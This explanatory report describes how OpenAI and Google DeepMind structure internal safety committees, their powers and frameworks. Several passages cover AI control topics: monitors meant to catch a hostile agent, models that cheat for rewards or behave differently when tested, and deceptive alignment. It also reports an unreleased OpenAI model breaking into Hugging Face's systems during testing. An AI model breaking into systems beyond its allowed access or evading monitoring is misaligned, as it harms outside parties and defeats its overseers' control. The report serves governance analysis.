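# Internal safety councils and review committees at AI developers

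## What an internal safety committee is

An internal safety committee is a standing group of employees at a company that builds AI models. Its members come from different departments and judge whether models and projects built by other staff are safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes two such committees at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against the company's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council recommends safety measures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Companies also call such committees "boards" or "forums", and the name does not reliably indicate what a committee can do.

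The easiest way to see where a committee fits is to follow a model from training to release.

### From training to release

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous dataset, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves, including which instructions it follows and what it refuses. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that its staff align the model with human preferences during post-training, then "red-team" it by deliberately attacking it to find failures, and then add monitoring and enforcement to the product around it. These measures are all safeguards, a term for anything that reduces the chance that a model causes harm, including refusals, monitoring, limits on access and security against theft.

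A developer's own staff and systems may use a model well before customers see it. This is internal deployment, while release to customers or the public is external deployment. The two have different risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, pairs research with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. A misaligned model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

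Developers test models for the most severe risks under a safety framework, a published policy on how they look for these risks and what they do if they find them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced its third version in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

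OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the route in unusual detail. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Every covered model first goes through automated tests. Staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires extra safeguards. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to measure what it can do when someone gets past the refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

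The results go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group. The group may find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by experts. For a model over the threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and an estimate of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a person they designate makes the decision. With a major release, the company publishes a system card (others call it a model card), which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

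Someone has to approve or reject a model at other stages besides release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, also provides for approving continued development and internal use if the residual risk is acceptable. A model that reaches Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, needs safeguards during development, whether or not anyone plans to release it.

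That provision became a practical matter in 2026, when OpenAI faced a decision about training before it faced one about release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, the company disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Two weeks after the August disclosure, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

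By late September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that becomes normal practice, reviewers will have documentation to read during training as well as at the end. The details above may also change, since Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

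### Five marks of a safety committee

In the rest of this report, "safety committee" means a group with five features that distinguish it from the many other people at a developer who work on safety and the many meetings that discuss it.

1. It is standing. The group exists before a given model arrives and after it ships. A crisis group that meets over one incident and then breaks up doesn't count.
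2. Its members come from several departments, so that people who know about security, law, research or the product hear the same case.
3. It has a written remit. Someone who was not in the room can then check whether a model should have come before the committee.
4. It works on material that others submit. Members read test results; they do not, as committee members, run the tests. This makes the committee only as well informed as the reports it gets.
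5. It issues a recommendation or a decision. A discussion group that leaves nothing behind for anyone to follow or reject is something else.

The fourth mark best distinguishes a committee from a safety team, which is a group of staff under one manager whose daily work is safety research, testing, safeguards or policy. Google had both in 2019. According to 9to5Google (2019), a "responsible innovation team" handled day-to-day operations and initial assessments, while a group of senior experts and a council of senior executives handled the hardest questions. OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 also provided for both, with a Preparedness team to do the work and a "cross-functional advisory body" to help leadership and the board with safety decisions. Leading such a team is hands-on work. OpenAI's late 2025 job listing for a head of preparedness covered the technical strategy and execution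 of the framework, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

A developer can disband a safety team without abolishing the committee that reads its reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Disbanding a team would still change who writes the reports, which matters to a committee with no testers of its own.

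A board committee consists of company directors, who oversee management. OpenAI has two bodies with similar names. Its Safety and Security Committee is a board committee, while its Safety Advisory Group, as the news report *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* states, consists of staff. A responsible officer is one named person whose job includes making sure the company follows its safety framework.

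A committee with advisory power can make recommendations, but someone else may decide otherwise. A committee with approval power must consent before a project can go ahead, and it can veto the project by withholding consent. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives an example of each. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", whereas the company's AGI Futures Council offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management.

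These labels are safer to apply to particular decisions than to whole bodies. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, only advises on whether to release a model, but it approves the threat models (accounts of how severe harm might come about) on which the company bases its thresholds. Approval power does not always make a body strong, since members who owe their places to the executive who wants the launch may seldom withhold consent. An advisory body whose advice the whole company can read may be harder to ignore than its formal position suggests.

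### Hard cases

A shared superior doesn't by itself disqualify a committee, because every employee ultimately works under the chief executive. Whether it qualifies depends on how far down the members' reporting lines meet. If the heads of research, security, law and product have no common boss below the chief executive, the committee clearly has the second mark. A committee whose members run testing, monitoring and policy inside one safety department looks more like that department's management meeting.

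OpenAI's descriptions of its Safety Advisory Group show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a committee's members come from more than one department. On the same day in April 2025, OpenAI described it as a cross-functional group of "OpenAI leaders" in the framework and as a cross-functional team of "internal safety leaders" in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Safety leaders could all work in one department, but "cross-functional" suggests that they don't, and on that basis the group qualifies. Its members may still not be independent of the people whose plans they review, because a committee can have all five marks without that independence.

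Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is hard to classify for a different reason: its main job is to decide whether models ship, and its name doesn't mention safety. But Google also describes launch review as the stage at which staff evaluate a wide array of risks and whether the guardrails address them. A body that can stop a release on those grounds functions as a safety committee, and it would be odd to exclude it because its name lacks the word "safety" while including a "safety council" that can only comment. Google's paragraph on governance forums gives the forum's power but not its membership, so the second mark has to be taken partly on trust. The AGI Futures Council fits less well, because it mixes senior managers with directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and considers long-term questions rather than a particular model and its test results.

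Some panels are made up of outsiders. The best known is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which lasted nine days. Google had published its AI Principles in 2018, after a backlash over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 26 March 2019 it announced the council to complement the internal structure that applied those principles (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). Google asked eight people, including technology experts, digital ethicists and people with a background in public policy, to advise on questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias. It planned four meetings during 2019 (Adams, *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*) and a published report at the end of the year (NDTV, *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics*).

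The council never got that far. Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter objecting to one member, Kay Coles James, over what they called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, pulled out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* describes this as a resignation, while Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that one invitee declined to join. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it and would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

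By the five marks, the council had a remit of sorts and was meant to issue recommendations. But its members came from outside the company, its programme ran only to the end of the year, and it was to consider broad issues rather than test reports on a model awaiting release. It was an outside advisory panel, and would have remained one had Google kept it. Members of such a panel have an advantage over staff because their careers do not depend on the company. But Google could do without them because it already had an internal structure for deciding hard cases, and it announced the council's closure in one paragraph. In December 2025, OpenAI also planned an outside advisory panel, a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners, according to *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief (Coulton, 2025).

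Last, a single officer may hold the powers that another company gives to a committee. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff report possible breaches to that officer anonymously. Under an earlier version, the chief executive and this officer received a report on a model's capabilities and made the final determination together. The post is standing, has a written remit, works on submitted reports and produces decisions, which are four of the five marks of a committee. It lacks the fifth, which is the reason for having a committee, because the officer can consult widely but doesn't need anyone from another department to agree. The advantage of a single officer is that everyone knows who made the decision.

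### What to ask of any such body

Since titles settle so little, six questions help in reading a company's description of its committee.

- Who sits on it? OpenAI's 2025 framework does not identify the members of the Safety Advisory Group, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted. Without names, or at least job titles, outsiders can't tell which departments have a voice.
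- Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? It matters a good deal whether this is the same person who answers for the launch date.
- What must staff submit, and when? In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, in the account its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave, which Constantin reported, the company had underestimated what it could do. A remit that starts at external deployment would miss a case like this, and so would one that leaves staff to send in only the models they already find worrying.
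- What comes out? It may be a decision, a recommendation with reasons, or a set of conditions that someone later has to check.
- Who can overrule it, and does that person have to give reasons?
- Who learns of the outcome? OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. For the public it promises the scope of the tests, the results and its reasoning for the deployment decision. The committee's own recommendation is not on that list, so a reader of a system card may have no way to know whether the company followed the advice it got.

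## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: advice without a veto

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which it called a beta. The group's current rules come from version 2, dated April 2025. OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A rewrite was under way by August, but OpenAI still referred readers to the April 2025 text when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Most of version 2's provisions on the group's authority are in Appendix B, which is one page long.

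### Members and chair

In the framework, "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint some of them so that the group keeps its experience while new people join. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so members don't have to agree or vote. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate but sets no separate term for the post.

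The rules set no minimum number of members and no quorum, and they don't reserve a seat for any department. OpenAI says only that the group should bring "a diversity of perspectives" to the evidence on catastrophic risk. The rules also don't provide for dissenting opinions. If four members think a model's safeguards are too weak and the chair disagrees, the chair's view can become the group's recommendation, and no one is required to tell leadership that the other four disagreed.

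Few of the group's members are publicly known. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group had been working under Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI employee. Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the Frontier Governance Framework names a chair, so readers can't tell from them who holds the post now or whether it has rotated.

### How a review runs

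The first thing to settle is whether a model needs a review at all. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives several examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- an AI agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it
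- an existing model whose conditions of use change a lot, for instance because customers can now download it or train it further
- a minor update that turns out to be much more capable than expected.

In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether a model falls under the framework. This power matters because a model outside the framework needs no reports or recommendation.

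The automated tests and the Capabilities Report come next. To judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, the group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than relying on the scores alone. It can ask for a deep dive if it is unsure. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold, even without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule this out.

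Work on safeguards can start before the group makes a finding. For each safeguard going into the Safeguards Report, staff choose a measure of how well it works and a level it must reach. The report should also include any notable limits of its information.

Suppose the worry is that a novice could use the model to make a known pathogen. Staff might argue that users can't get the help they need because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). They could support this by showing how much effort expert attackers needed to break through. They might argue instead that monitors would catch a malicious user in time, and point to how quickly the company has fixed earlier jailbreaks. Or they might restrict the model to people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

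A misaligned model calls for different arguments, since there may be no malicious user to stop. Staff could try to show that the model can't carry out the harm on its own or lacks the access it would need. They could also claim that a second AI system monitors the model's actions and would stop a harmful one. OpenAI suggests testing that claim by having red-teamers train an agent to be hostile and checking how often the monitor catches it.

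OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments may need few new ones. If so, the group will spend much of its time deciding whether evidence about safeguards gathered for the last model still holds for the next one.

In judging whether the safeguards are enough, the group considers the model's abilities, the harms they could lead to, the evidence in the Safeguards Report, and the existing risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

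The group ends its review by recommending deployment, asking for more evaluation, or finding the safeguards insufficient and proposing a remedy. It has no separate option to simply recommend against release. A finding of insufficient safeguards comes close, because OpenAI's rules forbid deploying a High model without sufficient ones. But the rules steer the group towards fixing problems so that a launch can go ahead, and it must try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm.

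The group also has a fast track for emergencies, which is not meant for hurried launches. Staff can ask the group to handle a report urgently if a severe risk develops quickly, for example because they learn something alarming about a model they thought was safe. The chair then works with leadership on any immediate response. Neither the ordinary procedure nor the fast track has a deadline.

OpenAI commits to keeping a record of the relevant reports, the group's decision and its reasons. Any employee can ask for a summary or report a suspected breach of the framework. The group can choose to ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence.

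### What the group can decide

The group's authority varies with the question in front of it.

| Question | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Are the threat models sound? | Approves them | No separate role given |
| Does the framework cover a doubtful case? | Makes the final ruling | No separate role given |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Makes a finding or asks for deeper study | Decides on the recommendations that follow |
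| Are the safeguards sufficient? | Makes an assessment and recommends next steps | Decides, and may accept the residual risk |
| Should OpenAI deploy the model? | Recommends | Decides |
| Should the framework change? | Reviews proposals and recommends | Decides |

The group, then, can only advise on a model's release, though descriptions of its role can suggest otherwise. In the April 2025 announcement, OpenAI described the group's recommendations as "ranging from approving deployment" to requesting stronger protections. "Approving" here must mean recommending approval, because OpenAI wrote in the next sentence that leadership receives the group's guidance and makes the final decision.

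In Appendix B, OpenAI writes that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has no ability to "filibuster", a US Senate term for using long debate to prevent a vote. This is clearly meant to stop a slow or divided committee from blocking a launch by never finishing its review.

The wording is broader than that purpose requires. It doesn't limit the exception to urgent cases or require leadership to give the group a reasonable time to respond. Taken alone, it would let the chief executive approve a model that the group had never discussed. But other provisions require staff to submit a Capabilities Report for every covered model and make the group responsible for a recommendation on every covered deployment. The reading that fits all these provisions is that the group must receive its papers and do its work, but leadership's decision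 stands whether or not that work is finished.

Leadership may not deploy a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, whatever anyone recommends. But the person who has to meet this standard also decides whether OpenAI has met it. The same person decides whether to change the standard, since amendments to the framework follow the usual process of a recommendation from the group and a decision by leadership. The check on this power is the board, which sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision.

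Even the group's power to decide what the framework covers is not quite secure. OpenAI gives the group the "final determination" in doubtful cases but makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions". The framework has no rule for resolving a conflict between the two. The more specific provision would normally prevail, but the chief executive appoints the people who would have to insist on it.

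### From the beta to the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published the beta of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after its board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The basic arrangement was already in place. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members for a year at a time, a Preparedness team evaluated the models, the group reviewed that team's work, and the board oversaw the whole arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, noted that recent events at OpenAI had shown how important it was for the right people to make decisions. He also liked that the beta set separate thresholds for deploying a model and for continuing to train it.

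Version 2 kept the same chain of command but changed the reports sent up it. In the beta, staff scored each model on a "Preparedness Scorecard" before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI now calls the post-safeguard score a flawed approach. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a test about pathogens, but its low score is little help in predicting what happens once someone gets past the refusals. Version 2 therefore covers abilities and safeguards in separate reports, which OpenAI acknowledges parallel similar reports in Anthropic's policy.

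This gives the group better evidence, but at fewer fixed points in development. The beta called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. Version 2 requires tests before deployment and makes earlier ones depend on OpenAI's forecasts. The company also dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which it said had played no part in operations, and gave less priority to safety drills. It moved persuasion out of the framework and downgraded nuclear and radiological risks to a subject for further research. AI self-improvement, previously part of a wider "model autonomy" category, became its own category.

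The beta also assigned the evaluations and reports to the Preparedness team by name, whereas Version 2 doesn't specify which team compiles the Capabilities Report. This gave OpenAI more freedom to reorganise the Preparedness team well before the dispute Constantin reported over whether that team still exists.

The Frontier Governance Framework adds a second set of definitions with much lower thresholds. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the newer document includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from the older framework a year earlier. For manipulation, OpenAI expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release, and it describes its approach as exploratory.

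The Safety Advisory Group has three small roles in this document. The most important concerns the written justification that OpenAI must now keep for regarding a model's risks as acceptable. The justification has to include the foreseeable conditions under which it would stop holding, a useful requirement that version 2 doesn't impose on the group's own recommendations. OpenAI bases the justification on recommendations from the group and from outside experts, "as available and appropriate". If that qualification applies only to the experts, the justification always draws on the group's advice, but if it applies to both, OpenAI could write one without the group. Given the filibuster clause, the second reading can't be dismissed.

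The group's other roles are smaller. Outside experts may help it assess a planned deployment. The group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose amendments to the document, and the legal department runs the amendment process. OpenAI presents material changes to its board's safety committee and to the directors of its Irish company, and publishes them with reasons within 30 days. The document adds nothing further about who decides on deployments and refers readers back to Appendix B.

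### Training runs and internal use

The group's remit includes some systems that OpenAI has not released. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. During development, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company selects a checkpoint (a saved state of the partly trained model) for review.

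A trigger based on forecasts fails when the forecast is wrong, as it was for the model that broke into Hugging Face. A company that underestimates a model is unlikely to send it to a committee early. OpenAI's later fix for monitoring doesn't depend on such a forecast. According to Constantin, the company now requires close monitoring of reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol, one of Astra's predecessors. The system samples every token (a small unit of text that a model produces), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and requires about 20% more computing. A similar rule for the Safety Advisory Group would require every large training run above a set capability level to come before it.

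Version 2 does have a firm rule for training at the Critical level. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. OpenAI then had to make decisions about a Critical model under a framework that required it to halt development, which helps to explain why a rewrite became urgent.

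OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, set out a much stricter way of approving training runs. Ideally, the documentation for a run would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI admits that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

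*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, describes three areas that the documentation has to cover. The first is training. Staff check the data and repair faulty exercises so that the model doesn't learn to earn rewards by cheating, and they watch for signs that it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The second is containment, which includes hardening the sandbox and the systems that run it, and keeping tamper-proof records of the model's actions. The third is live monitoring, with the run pausing automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

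Another staff member then writes a dissent report, a step with no counterpart in the Safety Advisory Group's rules. This person looks for flaws in the argument and makes a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects.

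Neither Bu nor 凤凰网 lists the Safety Advisory Group among the reviewers, but Bu reports that internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety case, and that auditors should be able to check it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected them to change, so they are not yet settled rules like Appendix B's. As they stand, however, they let at least three executives each veto training on their own, while the whole advisory group cannot veto a release.

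In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's technical controls at each stage. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), models are trained without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A committee cannot act that quickly and does not need to, but it can be useful earlier by asking whether the controls are good enough for the particular model and who has tried to break them.

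These arrangements don't clearly cover all internal use. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internally deployed ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. It doesn't identify who approves further development and internal use. If staff use a powerful model widely but customers never see it, the group appears to have a role if version 2 covers the model. The group itself appears to decide whether version 2 applies in doubtful cases.

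### Is a veto worth having?

The best argument for OpenAI's design is that one identifiable person is responsible for each decision. If a committee had to consent, a chief executive could say after an accident that the experts had approved the model, and each expert could say that the chair had decided. Appendix B makes it hard for the chief executive to pass responsibility to anyone except a delegate he or she chose.

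The other main argument is speed, both in launching models and in withdrawing them. A chief executive who can act without the group can pull a dangerous model immediately, without waiting for a quorum. OpenAI also updates its models often, which is its stated reason for relying on automated tests. A committee that had to approve every covered update could become a bottleneck, and colleagues would soon press it to approve updates without careful review.

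The case against a purely advisory role is that leadership can ignore the advice without anyone outside the company noticing. For example, the group might find the safeguards for a High model insufficient and propose another month of work. The chief executive could disagree, accept the residual risk and release the model the next day. Employees can ask what the group advised, and the board can demand a report, but OpenAI does not have to mention the group's disagreement in the explanation it publishes.

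OpenAI could reply that its employees are the check, since many of them would notice a gap between the advice and the decision, but that depends on their feeling free to ask and to complain. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed them in 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group and two other bodies, as holders of "oversight responsibility for safety". The letter gives only their side. If employees are afraid to speak, though, the right to a summary is less useful than it was in April 2025, because they have to come forward to use it.

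The September guidelines weaken the argument that speed justifies the present design. Interrupting a frontier training run is very expensive, yet OpenAI proposes to let any one of several executives do it. If vetoes can work there, it is hard to see why they couldn't work for the release of a Critical model. The guidelines do support the argument from accountability, however. Named office-holders hold the vetoes, and Bu reports that the leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI could apply the same idea to releases by giving the group's chair a veto and putting the chair's name and reasons on the record.

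A smaller change would address the secrecy and leave the chief executive in charge. OpenAI could publish the group's recommendation with each major release and require the chief executive to give reasons for departing from it. This follows almost directly from the argument from accountability, since people can't hold a decision-maker to account for rejecting advice they don't know about. But members who know that the public will read their recommendation may write it more cautiously, or settle disagreements with the chief executive before writing anything down. Keeping the underlying reports confidential would reduce that pressure but not remove it.

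## Google DeepMind's safety councils and launch review

At Google DeepMind, several bodies share the kind of review that OpenAI assigns to one Safety Advisory Group. Google has publicly described four of them.

| Body | Chair or lead | Other members | What it considers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Not named | Research, projects and collaborations | Evaluations and advice to teams |
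| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Not named | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommendations on safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not named | Not named | New models awaiting release | Approval |
| AGI Futures Council | Not named | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term opportunities, risks and effects of AGI | Recommendations to the board and management |

The Launch Review forum is the only one of the four that Google describes as approving anything. The others advise, though they may have considerable influence inside the company.

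### The Responsibility and Safety Council

This council has the broadest remit. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, it evaluates the company's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. This includes much work that never becomes a Gemini model, such as a scientific tool or a partnership with another organisation. Google can change the principles the council applies, as it did in 2025.

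Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility, chair the council together. The pairing makes sense, since King's job is to understand the risks and Ibrahim has the seniority to get other departments to act. The page doesn't specify what a team has to submit, or when. Its description could fit a council that routinely reviews every major project or one that mostly helps teams that ask.

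The description also gives the council no veto. An evaluation could in principle end in a refusal, but Google says the council works by "advising and partnering with" research and product teams, which sounds more like helping them improve a plan. That is useful early in a project, when plans are easy to change, but people who helped design a set of safeguards may later find it harder to call them inadequate.

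DeepMind previously had an Institutional Review Committee, whose cases included the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. The Responsibility and Safety Council looks like its successor. On its page, Google calls the council "longstanding", although Google DeepMind dates only from 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research group. The page doesn't mention the older committee, so the succession is an inference, and it's unclear how much of the committee's procedure survived. The council had its present name and much the same remit by September 2024, when Belias (2024) described it in the presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*.

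This council and the AGI Safety Council almost certainly still existed in February 2026, although Google's progress report that month raised some doubt by naming neither in its paragraph on governance forums. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the paragraph was mostly about launches. A month later, Google DeepMind's page still described both councils in the present tense, with Ibrahim and King in charge of the first and Legg in charge of the AGI Safety Council. The page had been kept up to date, since it gives King's newer title of vice-president, and King was a senior director when Dragan and colleagues described the council in April 2025. Google DeepMind's responsibility team then moved in August 2026, so March is the latest date for which the chairs are reasonably certain.

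### Two councils for AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council. The council analyses the risks of AGI and the best ways to handle them, then recommends safety measures. Google doesn't specify who receives these recommendations or whether they have to respond.

The council has staff support. Google DeepMind's 2024 job advertisement *AGI Safety Manager* listed running the council's operations as a core duty of a manager in the company's Responsible Development & Innovation team. The manager would also help anticipate the risks of AGI and assess the company's AGI projects. If a manager from a responsibility team organises the meetings, the council depends less on project leaders to report problems with their own projects.

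The AGI Safety Council works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Dragan and colleagues say that evaluating AGI projects involves both. A project to build agents that do AI research, for example, might raise questions about both the AI Principles and losing control of the agents. Google hasn't explained which council would take the lead, or what would happen if only one was satisfied.

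The AGI Futures Council has a similar name but a different role, and safety is only part of its agenda. Google says its topics include spreading the benefits of AGI, priorities in technical safety and security, ambitious scientific projects, and agreement on national and international standards.

The council's advantage is that its members include Alphabet directors, who can question Google's managers directly and take what they learn back to a board with authority over the whole company. But the council advises the same board and management from which it draws its members, so directors who helped write a recommendation may be less inclined to challenge it when it reaches them.

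### Launch review

The Launch Review forum approves model releases, but Google reviews the products built on those models separately. These products go through a central expert risk review and various forums of their own. A new Gemini model and a new Chrome feature that uses it can therefore have different reviewers.

Some safeguards belong to the product rather than the underlying model. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, it added a second AI model that vetoes actions that don't match what the user asked for. It also limited which websites' data the agent could use and required a person to confirm payments and social media posts. A forum that examined only the underlying model could assess little of this. It also may not know everything that product teams will later connect the model to.

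Google hasn't published a list of the papers that the forum receives. Some of the evidence comes from outside the company. In a report to the OECD, Google (2025) said that independent groups design their own tests of its frontier models and that the results go periodically to the internal team and to "governance groups". For Gemini 1.5, some of these testers worked full-time and others a day or two a week. Their independence makes the results valuable, but "periodically" leaves open whether the results arrive before a launch decision, and Google doesn't identify the governance groups.

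### What the Frontier Safety Framework requires

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's main document on who decides what to do about a model with dangerous abilities. It has had four versions since May 2024.

The range of risks that reviewers must consider has grown. According to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). AGORA's summary of the second version adds deceptive alignment, in which a model hides that its goals differ from those its developers intended (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Version 3.0 required a review of the safety case before deployment for any model at a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for its main capability thresholds (Google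 DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). But Google still treated misalignment as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting that risk.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest version listed by the company in July. It adds Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels if it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Before Google releases a model at that level, reviewers must now judge whether its misalignment risk is acceptable, which version 3.0 did not clearly require.

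Under the central provision, once a model has reached a Tracked or Critical level, Google may deploy it externally "only after the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. This gives the governance function a power to approve releases that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group doesn't have.

Google doesn't identify the governance function. The Launch Review forum is the most natural candidate, since it approves model releases, but the function could also be one of the councils, a body elsewhere in Google, or even a department or a single executive. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a critique by a staff member at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the new version refers to "Google" where earlier ones referred to "Google DeepMind". The change may be only stylistic, but it makes it harder to assume that the decision stays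 within Google DeepMind.

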